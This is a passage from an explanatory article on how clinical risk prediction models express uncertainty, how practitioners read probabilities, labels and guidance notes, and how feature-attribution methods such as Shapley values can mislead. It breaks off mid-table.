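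Some tools already show an interval. The CRASH calculator estimates the risk of death or severe disability six months after a traumatic brain injury. Riley and colleagues entered the details of a hypothetical 54-year-old and got a risk of 59%, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. They consider him high risk anywhere in that range. By contrast, they say an interval of 8.1% to 89.1% would raise doubts about using the model for that patient at all. IMPACT, another calculator for brain injury, gives no interval.

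A recent proposal expresses the same uncertainty as a number of patients. *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk*, a news article about work by Thomassen and colleagues, describes this as the effective number of similar patients behind a prediction. As a rough illustration from the CRASH example, doctors who simply counted outcomes among patients exactly like the 54-year-old would have needed about 80 of them to get an interval of that width. "Based on the equivalent of 80 patients like this one" may be easier to grasp than a pair of percentages, but the reader must still judge whether 80 is enough.

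Developers can also use redrawn data to make the prediction more stable. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes bagging, a technique in which machine-learning researchers average the results of many models, each built on redrawn data.

### The same patients under different models

The bootstrap keeps the developers' list of features and type of model fixed, so it cannot show how a patient's predicted risk would change if they had chosen others. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, using QRISK2, a model British doctors used to estimate ten-year cardiovascular risk. At the time, national guidelines in England recommended considering a statin at a risk of 10% or more.

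The researchers used the records of 3,855,660 people aged 25 to 84 who had no history of cardiovascular disease or statin treatment. They first built a model with the same features as QRISK2 (model A), then added more information in stages and measured how each person's predicted risk changed. The table covers women whose predicted risk was 9% to 10% under model A.

| Model | What the researchers added | Risks of the middle 95% of these women |
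|---|---|---|
| B | The extra features in QRISK3, such as migraine and severe mental illness | 8.0–13.5% |
| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, a heart abnormality and recent use of health care | 7.7–16.1% |
| D | Calendar year | 4.9–15.0% |
| E | Region of England | 4.6–15.5% |
| F | A better method of filling in missing measurements | 4.4–16.3% |

The ordinary confidence interval for these women under model A averaged 9.1% to 9.9%. It was narrow because the dataset was enormous, and it covered only the uncertainty from limited data. It did not account for regional differences, for example. Model A gives a woman in the North West the same figure as a woman in London with the same features, although the study's estimates put the rate of cardiovascular disease about 30% higher in the North West.

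The usual measures of performance barely changed. Harrell's C, a version of the c statistic for outcomes over time, was 0.86 for women under model A and 0.87 under all the others. Harrell's C depends only on whether the model ranks pairs of people correctly. In a population aged 25 to 84, many pairs consist of a young adult and a pensioner, which any sensible model will rank correctly. A model can therefore have a high C and still move many people across a treatment threshold. Of the women with a predicted risk of 10% to 11% under model A, 57% fell below 10% under model F.

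The six figures for a woman are not equally good, because some of this variation reflects a correctable fault in model A. Cardiovascular disease became about 4% less common each year, after allowing for the other features, and a model that leaves out this trend will overestimate the risk of today's patients. Pate and colleagues calculated that model F would move about 3.8 million people in England below the statin threshold, mostly because of this trend. In their abstract they describe these people as becoming eligible for statins, but their calculation shows the opposite. But the researchers had no data on diet or exercise, and they think the true uncertainty is much larger than they could measure.

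A patient's predicted risk depends on the type of model as well as the features. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared predictions of cardiovascular risk for 3.6 million patients at 391 English general practices. According to Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction*, all 19 models did well enough for the population as a whole. But patients whose predicted risk was 9.5% to 10.5% on a conventional calculator had predicted risks of 2.9% to 9.2% in a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 2.4% to 7.2% in a neural network.

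Both machine-learning ranges lie entirely below the conventional one, which suggests a systematic cause rather than chance. The probable cause is censoring, which occurs when researchers lose track of a patient before the ten years are up, for example because she moves to another practice. A model that counts her as having stayed healthy will underestimate long-term risk. Li and colleagues advise against using models that ignore censoring for long-term predictions. They also warn in The BMJ's press release about the study, *Further scrutiny needed before they are used to make clinical decisions* (2020), that an arbitrary change of modelling technique could change the treatment decision. Their results support that warning, but a doctor choosing between models that both handle censoring properly might find less disagreement than these ranges suggest.

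### The dispute over individual risk

If a patient's figure depends this much on the developers' choice of group and model, group data might not support any judgement about an individual. Psychologists and statisticians have debated this for tools such as the VRAG, which courts and hospitals use when deciding whether to detain people. In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) ask how precisely such tools estimate risk in individual cases. They had concluded that the margins of error were so wide that an individual's result was "virtually meaningless".

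Their argument relied on a standard formula for the confidence interval of a proportion, which gives wider intervals for smaller groups. In the fifth VRAG category, 41 of 116 offenders (35%) committed another violent act. The formula gives an interval of 27% to 44% for the group. To get an interval for one person, Hart and his co-authors kept the proportion at 35% and changed the number of people from 116 to 1, which gave 3% to 91%.

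Imrey and Dawid reject this calculation. A group of one cannot contain 0.35 of a reoffender, so the numbers entered into the formula do not describe a possible observation. The formula also relies on an approximation that fails for very small groups. If a person's true risk is 20%, a supposed 95% interval from a single observation will contain it only 80% of the time. And the formula still estimates a group's risk, whatever number of people is entered.

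They also argue that no formula could produce the interval Hart and his co-authors wanted. In one hypothetical population, everybody has a 60% risk of reoffending. In another, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. In either population, researchers who pick two people at random and follow them up will see two reoffenders with probability 0.36, one with probability 0.48 and none with probability 0.16. Larger samples don't help, because each person still provides only one outcome. The data therefore contain no information about how far individual risks differ from the group average.

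Researchers could tell the two populations apart if they could observe each person's outcome five times. Everyone in the second population would have five identical results, while most people in the first would have a mixture. Doctors can do something like this for migraines or epileptic seizures, where a patient's own history shows how often attacks occur. Mr Lowe has a series of PHQ-9 scores, but he will finish this course of treatment only once, so his probability of improving comes from other patients with similar scores.

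Imrey and Dawid distinguish an individualised risk, which is the risk in a group chosen to match the person, from an individual risk, which would belong to that person alone. Prediction models provide individualised risks. Phrases like "her risk" blur the distinction by attributing a group's frequency to one member.

An individualised risk can still be useful. A hospital can prevent more sickness with the same number of doses if it gives more anti-nausea drugs to patients in groups where 77% are sick and fewer to patients in groups where 20% are, even though nobody can say which patients benefited. Insurers rely on the same principle when they charge young drivers more. The group figure might be wrong for a particular patient, but the same is true of a judgement based on a practitioner's experience, which also comes from other patients.

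But a practitioner may know something that the model doesn't include. Mr Lowe's supporter has read that he lost his job, so she can place him in a narrower group, although she has no figures on how patients in that group fared. Imrey and Dawid say that few people would ignore a physical incapacity or brain lesion just because a statistical tool didn't account for it. They also cite decades of research in which statistical predictions usually matched or beat expert judgement. They think experiments are needed to find out whether practitioners improve predictions by adjusting them. They accept other objections to these tools, including small development samples, discrimination built into the data, and instruments that classify the same person differently with no objective reason to prefer one.

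### Whether to show an interval

Riley and colleagues recommend that developers report the uncertainty of their models' predictions, even where practitioners will base decisions on a single figure. Reviewers and regulators can use this information to reject a model that is too unstable, or to find groups of patients for whom it is unreliable. Showing a practitioner an uncertainty interval during an appointment is harder to justify.

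Suppose two patients each have an estimated risk of 12%, one with an interval of 11% to 13% and the other with an interval of 4% to 25%, and the threshold for treatment is 10%. If a doctor has to decide immediately, and 12% is the average of the plausible risks in both cases, she should treat both, because the expected number of heart attacks is the same. The wider interval matters if she can postpone the decision and get more information, for instance by measuring a cholesterol level that the program had filled in with an average. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the threshold. A 60–40 split might justify another test.

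Some patients want to know how uncertain a prediction is. Riley and colleagues quote a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer. A consultant had told the speaker's family that the patient had a 70% chance of survival. The speaker now wonders how reliable that figure was, and thinks that knowing its uncertainty interval might have led to different treatment. The speaker accepts that other families may not want this information, and Riley and colleagues agree that doctors should not always give it.

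These are good reasons to make intervals available, but patients' preferences don't show whether practitioners make better decisions when they see one. A direct test would give practitioners the same cases with and without intervals, and check whether those who saw intervals sought more information when the interval crossed the threshold. It would also need to measure how long they took, because SilverCloud's supporters have 10 to 15 minutes for a review and some were already unsure how to read a single percentage.

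Such a test should also check what practitioners think the interval covers. A doctor who sees "9.5% (9.1% to 9.9%)" may conclude that the patient is safely below the 10% threshold for a statin. In the study by Pate and colleagues, 29% of women with a risk of 9% to 10% under model A had a risk of 10% or more under model F.

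## General guidance on reading a prediction, and the patients it does not fit

General guidance covers the words or bands that stand for a probability, the format of the number, what the model is for, and when to show no prediction. It could also include a sentence for every doctor on what the model's uncertainty interval leaves out. This guidance is the same for every patient, so it will fit some patients badly.

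### Words

A label such as "likely", the kind SilverCloud's five boxes use, is quick to read, but readers attach very different numbers to the same word. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people who use avalanche forecasts in Scotland put "possible" at 35% on average, "likely" at 59% and "very likely" at 79%. The averages were in a sensible order, but individual answers covered almost the whole scale.

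Probability words are no clearer when they describe health. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that average readings of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, and of "common" from 34% to 71%. The European Commission's standard for drug labels uses "common" for side effects that affect 1% to 10% of people. A patient who takes the word in its everyday sense will greatly overestimate the risk.

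Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten randomised trials and found that side effects seemed more probable to people who read about them in words than to people who read numbers. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion about the European terms in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, which is part of a large review project called Making Numbers Meaningful. They based it on 12 findings that they rated highly credible. For other verbal terms, they found strong evidence that words and numbers leave different impressions, but they could not say in general which would make a probability seem larger.

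Words can also have a slant, which *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, by Dhami and Mandel, calls directionality. A designer could describe a 30% chance of improvement as "unlikely to improve" or "some chance of improving". Both are fair, but "unlikely" draws attention to failure and "some chance" to success. For a supporter who is close to giving up on a patient, the choice of wording may matter more than a change of a few percentage points.

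The obvious remedy is to give the number as well as the word. Some organisations publish a key defining their probability words, but *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that people often ignore such keys. One alternative it tested was to put the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people in which readers' interpretations were closer to an official scheme's meanings when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Readers who saw numbers were also better at telling low probabilities from high ones. SilverCloud keeps its percentages in a drop-down menu, so a supporter too rushed to open it sees only the word.

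Much of this evidence comes from lay readers. Making Numbers Meaningful covered only studies of people without medical training, according to *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a commentary from the same project. Practitioners who see a label every day might come to agree on what it means, though some of SilverCloud's supporters found the labels vague at first sight.

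### Numbers and bands

A percentage makes clear what the designers mean, but the format of a probability still affects how large it seems. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that "1 in 10" seems larger and more worrying than "10 in 100". They also found that a good outcome seems more probable when people read the chance of success than when they read the chance of failure, and all 11 findings on this agreed. "A 40% chance of improving" and "a 60% chance of not improving" are the same prediction, so a designer who picks either one influences the reader. These are two of the few effects in the review with moderate or strong evidence that they change people's intentions or behaviour as well as their impressions.

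Extra decimal places make a predicted risk harder to remember. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) describes a large study in which people remembered whole-number percentages best and did worse with each added digit. Few clinical models are stable enough to justify the decimals anyway.

Bands hide small differences that may mean nothing, but they exaggerate small differences at their edges. If a display has five bands, each 20 percentage points wide, Mr Lowe's label changes when his chance of improving goes from 39% to 41%, but stays the same when it then goes from 41% to 59%. When his figure is near an edge and a different sample of past patients could have moved it by a few points, his label is partly a matter of luck.

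Putting numbers on the bands is of limited help. Dhami and Mandel point out that giving a word a numerical range does not remove its imprecision. "Very unlikely (05–20%)" still covers a fourfold difference in probability. Ancker and colleagues report a finding that people identified risks less well from a band such as "up to a 1 in 10 chance" than from a single rate. A band is most useful when its boundary marks a change in what the practitioner does, as 10% did for statins in England. If practitioners would act the same way on both sides of a boundary, the band discards information without helping them decide.

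### Purpose, limits and the Model Facts label

A precise risk prediction is of little use to a practitioner who applies it to the wrong question. INFLUENCE is a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports that researchers later used the tool to guide the choice of that first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. A statement of the tool's purpose addresses this kind of mistake if people read it.

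In 2020, Sendak and colleagues proposed the Model Facts label, a standard format for such statements. It combines ideas from two earlier formats, the Model Card and the drug facts box. Model Cards, introduced at Google, are one- or two-page records in which developers describe a model's training data, intended uses and performance. Drug facts boxes set out a medicine's benefits and risks for patients. The Model Facts label is meant to help clinicians know "how, when, how not, and when not to use model output". It includes a table of performance results and a section on limits and inappropriate uses.

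Mingels interviewed eight clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI, all but a few of them in Dutch, and showed them three descriptions of the same model: a Model Card, a Model Facts label and the TRIPOD-AI checklist, a reporting standard for academic papers. They liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least. But they missed several things in Model Facts that the checklist had:

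- how many patients the developers had trained the model on
- which patients they had included and excluded
- how the training patients were divided among categories, such as stages of cancer

Most of them wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the patients used to build the model. One clinician asked whether a model built almost entirely on patients with one stage of lymph node disease would still suit a patient with the next stage. Another gave pregnancy as an example of an exclusion that doctors would overlook in practice. General text can answer these questions, and the practitioner already knows the details of their own patient.

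Clinicians found performance figures harder to interpret. They said they could not judge from an AUC whether a model was good enough for their decision, and one noted that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance of sensitivity and specificity. Several preferred to see false positives and false negatives at a stated threshold. Some also treated the number of training patients as a measure of reliability, but it is only a partial one, because even a huge dataset doesn't determine which features to use.

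The 16 people interviewed described the information they wanted, but interviews can't show that it would improve decisions. The participants doubted that busy colleagues would read it, and they wanted a short summary inside the software with more detail on demand. They also thought disclaimers would go unread or be forgotten, and the developers among them said the sections on limits were often too vague to use.

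Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that a disclaimer such as "We cannot predict the future of any one person" does not change readers' impressions of a probability. In one study in their companion review, people were worse at finding the numbers in a drug facts box when it came with instructions on how to read the table. This is only one study of lay readers, but designers should not assume that an unhelpful note is harmless.

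### Withholding the prediction

Designers can also withhold a prediction that could mislead, such as when the inputs are missing or poor, when the patient is unlike those in the training data, or when the outcome cannot happen. SilverCloud withholds predictions until a patient has completed three questionnaires. Someone still has to decide what happens to the patient next when no prediction is shown.

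Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what can happen when this goes badly by observing and interviewing nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. A Google system there screened eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and a patient could wait up to 10 weeks for a specialist to read a photograph. The system could read one in less than 10 minutes, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

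To keep the results accurate, the developers had set the system to reject poor-quality images. They had trained it on high-quality scans, while the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who couldn't take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some wasted time retaking or editing it.

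The rejection rule was defensible, since a blur can hide the part of the eye that matters. Much of the harm came from automatically referring patients with ungradable images, as the original protocol also did for patients who might be going blind. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed the image with the patient's records. This saved some patients an unnecessary journey and worry about what the specialist might find.

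A stricter rejection rule will tend to improve a system's accuracy on the images it accepts, because it excludes more of the difficult ones. Designers should therefore report accuracy together with how many patients get no result and what happens to them.

The developers Mingels interviewed thought it safest for the software to block predictions for patients outside a model's scope. Clinicians disagreed among themselves. One wanted to judge personally whether a patient was outside the scope, because some people in their 60s function like people over 70 or even 80, while some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests. Pop-up warnings would leave the decision with the clinician, but some participants expected colleagues to tire of them and click them away.

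### Three patients

SilverCloud's designers kept their guidance general partly because they thought a fixed interpretation would restrict how supporters used the predictions. We can check this with three invented patients who all fill in the PHQ-9. On that questionnaire, reliable improvement is a fall of at least 6 points, and caseness begins at a score of 10.

Ms Reid's score starts at 11 and finishes at 6. This is below caseness, so the service regards her score as recovered, but it has fallen by only 5 points and she has not reliably improved. Mr Shah's score falls from 24 to 17. He has reliably improved but still has serious symptoms. Ms Cole's score starts at 5, so it can't fall by the 6 points needed for reliable improvement, even if every symptom disappears.

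Suppose a model predicts all three outcomes correctly, giving Ms Reid and Ms Cole a low probability and Mr Shah a high one. (SilverCloud would show no prediction for Ms Cole.) The table shows how some possible guidance sentences would work for these three patients.

| Guidance | Ms Reid, 11 to 6 | Mr Shah, 24 to 17 | Ms Cole, starts at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A low probability means treatment is failing." | Misleads: she is nearly well | Does not apply | Misleads: she has no room to improve by 6 |
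| "A high probability means the patient is recovering." | Does not apply | Misleads: he is still 7 points above the caseness threshold | Does not apply |
| "A low probability matters only in severe cases." | Harmless at 6, but misleads if she is stuck at 11 | Does not apply | Harmless at 5, but misleads if she is getting worse |
| "This is the chance of a fall of at least 6 points by the end of treatment." | True | True | True, but no help |

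Someone who starts at a score of s has reliably improved at s − 6 or lower, and is below caseness at 9 or lower. The two targets coincide only when s is 15, so these patients are not rare exceptions. Patients who start between 10 and 14 can drop below caseness without a reliable improvement, as Ms Reid did. Patients who start at 16 or more can improve reliably and still be at caseness. Mr Lowe, who started at 16, would be in that position if he finished at exactly 10. "Reliable improvement" and "well again" are therefore different outcomes for nearly everyone, and treating them as the same will be wrong for some patients.

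### Too broad and too narrow

The first two sentences in the table are too broad, because low probabilities don't all mean the same thing, and neither do high ones. A supporter who believes these sentences may move Ms Reid to more intensive treatment than she needs, or fail to give Mr Shah the extra help he needs.

The rule "a low probability matters only in severe cases" is too narrow. It works for Ms Reid's recovery and Ms Cole's low starting score, but it would also lead supporters to dismiss warnings that deserve attention, which is the habit SilverCloud's designers feared. Severe depression on the PHQ-9 usually means a score of 20 or more. Mr Lowe started at 16, so a supporter who followed the rule would ignore a low probability for him even if his scores had not moved in six weeks.

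A supporter is more likely to catch an error of the first kind, because Ms Reid's score of 6 is on the same page as the prediction and "treatment is failing" looks odd beside it. But a supporter who has learned to disregard predictions for all but the most severe patients will not look closely enough to notice.

So the designers' claim holds for sentences that interpret a probability, but not for every fixed sentence. The definition in the last row of the table is also fixed, yet it misleads none of the three patients. It doesn't restrict how anyone uses the prediction, because it leaves open whether a 6-point fall is what this patient needs. SilverCloud's own note on mild symptoms is a cautious interpretation, but a supporter might not connect it with Ms Reid, whose starting score was above caseness.

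### When the reader supplies the meaning

A supporter who is given only a definition of the prediction still has to decide whether it is good or bad news before acting on it. An experienced supporter will see Ms Reid's score of 6 and realise why her chance of a 6-point fall is low, but a novice may see "unlikely" and conclude that the therapy isn't working. Novices may therefore arrive at the same broad reading that the designers chose to leave out.

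This risk seems real. In research on laboratory results, many people given a number without context took a nearly normal result as a reason to act. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, a systematic review, describes two studies in which people who saw near-normal results as numbers were significantly more likely to want to contact their doctor than people who saw the same results on a horizontal line. When the line also marked the level at which a result becomes harmful, substantially fewer people wanted to contact their doctor.

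Those were patients reading their own kind of result, and a trained supporter has more information to work with. But Thieme and colleagues were especially worried about novices, and few novices took part in SilverCloud's trial. No one has shown that they do well with a general note. The case for leaving a prediction's meaning open is strongest in a service where new staff discuss real predictions with a supervisor, and much weaker where they get only one training session and a drop-down menu.

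Labels that interpret a result can make readers respond too strongly. Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence that words such as "normal" or "positive" next to a test result amplify its effect in the direction the word suggests. This helps when the label is right for the patient, but a novice who accepts a wrong label will judge the patient less accurately than with no label.

### Guidance for defined groups

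Designers can avoid some of this by writing separate guidance for groups of patients they can identify from the record. For patients who scored 10 to 14 at the start and now score below 10, the display could read: "This patient is already below caseness. A low probability may mean only that the score has little room to fall further." For those who scored 16 or more at the start, it could read: "A patient can improve by 6 points and still have symptoms that need treatment." Ms Reid's supporter would see only the first note, and Mr Shah's would see only the second.

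Both notes follow from the definitions, so the designers could write them without analysing any data. They are still not tailored to the individual patient, but the word "may" allows the supporter to consider what they know about the patient.

Designers need evidence for any note about what usually happens. To write "Most patients in this group finish below caseness despite a low prediction", they first need the final scores of past patients in that group. If 70 of 100 such patients finished below caseness, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%, which supports "most". With the same share of only 20 patients, it would run from about 50% to 90%, which is too wide to support that word. Designers should also check calibration within the group, because a model can be right on average while its probabilities are too low for one group and too high for another.

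Dividing even a large dataset by several characteristics can leave some groups small. If SilverCloud's developers divided their 46,313 patients by four ranges of starting score, three patterns of change and five bands of predicted probability, the 60 groups would average about 770 patients, but some would have far fewer because the patients would not be spread evenly. Without demographic details, the developers also couldn't use these records to write a note for, say, older patients, or even to find out whether one was needed.

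Data alone won't show which groups to choose, either. The developers in Mingels's study said that people without a clinical background struggle to judge which limits are critical, and that clinicians should help write the warnings. They also suggested looking for misuse in practice sessions before the model is in use. For example, if a supporter in such a session proposes more intensive treatment for Ms Reid, that would show that her group needs a note.

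Each note also needs rechecking whenever the model changes. A warning to anaesthetists that the Utrecht nausea model overestimated the risk for day patients would have been sound under the earlier version, but could have led them to undertreat patients under the updated one.

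## Reasons given for one patient's prediction

A note written for a group of patients does not explain why the model predicted a high risk for one and a low risk for another. Developers usually try to explain this by assigning a share of each prediction to each of the patient's features (feature attribution). Mesinovic and Zhu reviewed 97 studies from 2019 to 2024 and found that the most popular method for ordinary health records was SHAP, software that calculates Shapley values.

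### How Shapley values work

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these values in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. In a risk prediction, they divide the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk among the features.

Mr Ames, an invented patient, is an old man in hospital with an infection. He has raised lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. A model with only two features, age and lactate, predicts a 40% risk that he will die within 30 days. The predicted risk for a baseline patient, who is younger and has normal lactate, is 10%. It would be 20% if the baseline patient had only raised lactate, and 15% if he were only old.

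The software divides up the 30 extra points by changing the baseline patient into Mr Ames one feature at a time. Each feature's share depends on which feature the software changes first.

| Order of changes | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first, then age | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 20 (from 20% to 40%) |
| Age first, then lactate | 25 (from 15% to 40%) | 5 (from 10% to 15%) |
| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

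The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 30. For any number of features, the value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's prediction when the features in S have the patient's values and all the others have baseline values. The sum runs over every possible S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to S. For lactate, S can be empty or contain age, and each case has a weight of ½, so the value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 25 = 17.5.

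A model with 15 features has 32,768 combinations of patient and baseline values, so for larger models the software usually estimates the result from a sample of combinations.

Lactate's 17.5 points depend on two choices that don't come from the data. The first is how to divide the points that appear only when both features are present. Lactate alone adds 10 points and age alone adds 5, and Shapley's rule splits the other 15 equally. An equal split is a sensible convention for business partners but has no particular medical meaning. The second choice is the baseline, as it was for Ms Hale's age. If the developers had chosen an old patient with normal lactate, the baseline risk would be 15%, and lactate would get 25 points and age none.

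### Three misreadings

From the chart, the doctor can conclude only that the model's output for Mr Ames is 30 points higher than its output for this baseline, and that Shapley's rule assigns 17.5 of those points to lactate.

Practitioners can mistake a feature that counted towards a prediction for a cause of the illness. Lactate, for example, is usually a sign of how sick an infected patient is, and a model can use a sign just as well as a cause. It can also use features that are neither. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for a Danish online therapy clinic that suggests which of four treatment programmes suits a patient. For one example patient, one of the three features that counted most towards the depression programme was not knowing which treatment to apply for, which may well help the model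 predict but isn't a symptom of depression.

Changing the feature also may not lower the patient's risk, because the model estimates risk and not the effect of treatment. A drug that cleared the lactate from Mr Ames's blood without treating the infection would lower his predicted risk but leave him as ill as before.

Finally, a doctor may assume that the listed reasons cover everything relevant about the patient. The list can include only features that the model uses, and displays usually shorten it. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses were shown a tool that listed the top three reasons for each alert. Nine of the 14 wanted information beyond vital signs, such as the patient's history and other illnesses.

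### Different methods give different reasons

Shapley values are one of several ways to divide a prediction. A simpler method, Occlusion-1, starts from the patient, resets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the prediction falls. A third possibility is to start from the baseline and add one feature. The results for Mr Ames are all correct:

| Method | Lactate | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
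| Add one feature to the baseline patient | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Shapley values | 17.5 | 12.5 | 30 |
| Take one feature away from Mr Ames (Occlusion-1) | 25 | 20 | 45 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 30-point rise. With more features, the mismatch can be large. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Joyce Acorn, a fictitious 65-year-old smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing. QCancer, a British tool that estimates the risk of an undiagnosed cancer, puts her risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet at 31.90%. According to the Occlusion-1 explanation, difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%", her age by 28.743% and indigestion by 22.111%. With the three smaller entries, the total is about 108 points, more than three times her estimated risk. Each entry is correct by itself,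 because removing any one of the main features lowers the risk a lot when the others are present. But a doctor who reads the entries as shares of her risk will be confused.

LIME, another method, makes small random changes to the patient's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network with seven features about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several people. Disagreement tended to increase with the complexity of the model and the number of features.

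Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. In an online study, 86% of responses showed that people settled them with an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. A practitioner usually won't face this choice or see the disagreement, because the developer will have picked one method and the screen will show only its list.

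Rahman and colleagues showed clinicians two patients whose deterioration the model had correctly predicted, each with reasons from two methods. For the first patient, the main reason from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and none of the other method's reasons did. The clinicians were not very worried about this. They said that an accurate alert would send them to the patient in any case, and they would then work out the cause themselves. This is reassuring for alerts meant only to get somebody to the bedside. But it is little guide to what clinicians do when an alert is wrong, since both predictions they saw were right.

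### What an attribution cannot reveal about the model

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that an attribution does not necessarily show how the model would respond to a change. If potassium has a large positive attribution, a higher potassium would not necessarily give a higher predicted risk. Even a reader who avoids all three misreadings might assume that it would.

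Suppose a model uses only blood potassium, which is dangerous when too low or too high, and the model's average prediction across the baseline patients is 10%. Because potassium is the only feature, it accounts for the whole difference between a patient's prediction and that average.

| Patient's potassium | Predicted risk | Credit to potassium | Predicted risk if potassium were slightly higher |
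|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | +20 points | Lower |
| Slightly raised | 10% | 0 | Higher |
| Very high | 30% | +20 points | Higher |

The first and third patients have the same attribution, but a rise in potassium would move their predictions in opposite directions. A small rise would increase the second patient's prediction, but the attribution is zero, so a doctor might conclude that potassium doesn't matter.

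The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average baseline prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate effects, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the patient.

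The proof uses two models. For inputs close to the patient's, one model's prediction rises with potassium and the other's falls. For inputs far from the patient's, the models can take whatever shape gives them the average predictions needed for both to receive the same attribution. A reader who sees only the attribution therefore cannot tell which model produced it. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's guess as a test with a sensitivity and a specificity, and show that its specificity can be no higher than 1 − sensitivity, which a coin toss already achieves with 50% for each.

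This worst-case result holds for families of models flexible enough to contain both constructed models, including neural networks of moderate size. Attributions might be more reliable for the models that developers actually train, so the researchers tested real networks. They trained ten on each dataset, drew 20 examples from each, and used the attributions to guess whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. On simple tabular data, gradients and LIME could do better.

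Most attribution methods correctly describe a linear model, and the Utrecht nausea model is linear until its last step. The methods can misdescribe more complicated models, so Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing those models directly. To see how the prediction depends on potassium, a developer can enter a range of potassium values, keep the other inputs the same and plot the predictions. The plot describes only the model's behavior, but a doctor could still mistake it for the effect of giving potassium.

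*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Creatinine and urea, for example, both rise in the blood when the kidneys fail. If developers retrain a model on a slightly different sample of patients, it might switch from relying mostly on creatinine to relying mostly on urea and remain just as accurate. The ranking must then change too, or it will be wrong about one version of the model. The remaining option is to leave the two features unranked against each other, which makes the ranking incomplete. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attribution fail, even for very simple functions, and that crediting the group as a whole avoids the problem.

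SilverCloud's models would have the same problem, since a patient who scored 15 last week will probably score something similar this week. Chance differences in training could determine whether a prediction of a poor outcome is attributed to the week 2 or the week 3 score. A supporter who saw "week 2 score" at the top of the list might waste part of a 15-minute review looking for what went wrong that week.

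### Whether people understand the charts

Several experiments have tested QCancer with general practitioners (GPs) and other potential users. Rago and colleagues summarise two earlier ones. In the first, GPs read about patients with possible cancer symptoms and then saw the tool's estimate. They changed how inclined they were to refer the patient to a specialist 26% of the time, and reversed their decision 3% of the time. The changed decisions were closer to clinical guidelines. In the second, the researchers added a chart of each feature's weight in the prediction. GPs did not trust or follow the tool any more with the chart than without it. One suggested reason was that they had trouble understanding the chart.

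Rago and colleagues then tested understanding with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each participant read four invented cases, each with a QCancer prediction and an explanation. Two explanations were SHAP charts. The other two used Occlusion-1, shown as charts to half the participants and as written lists to the rest.

People rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10:

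| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
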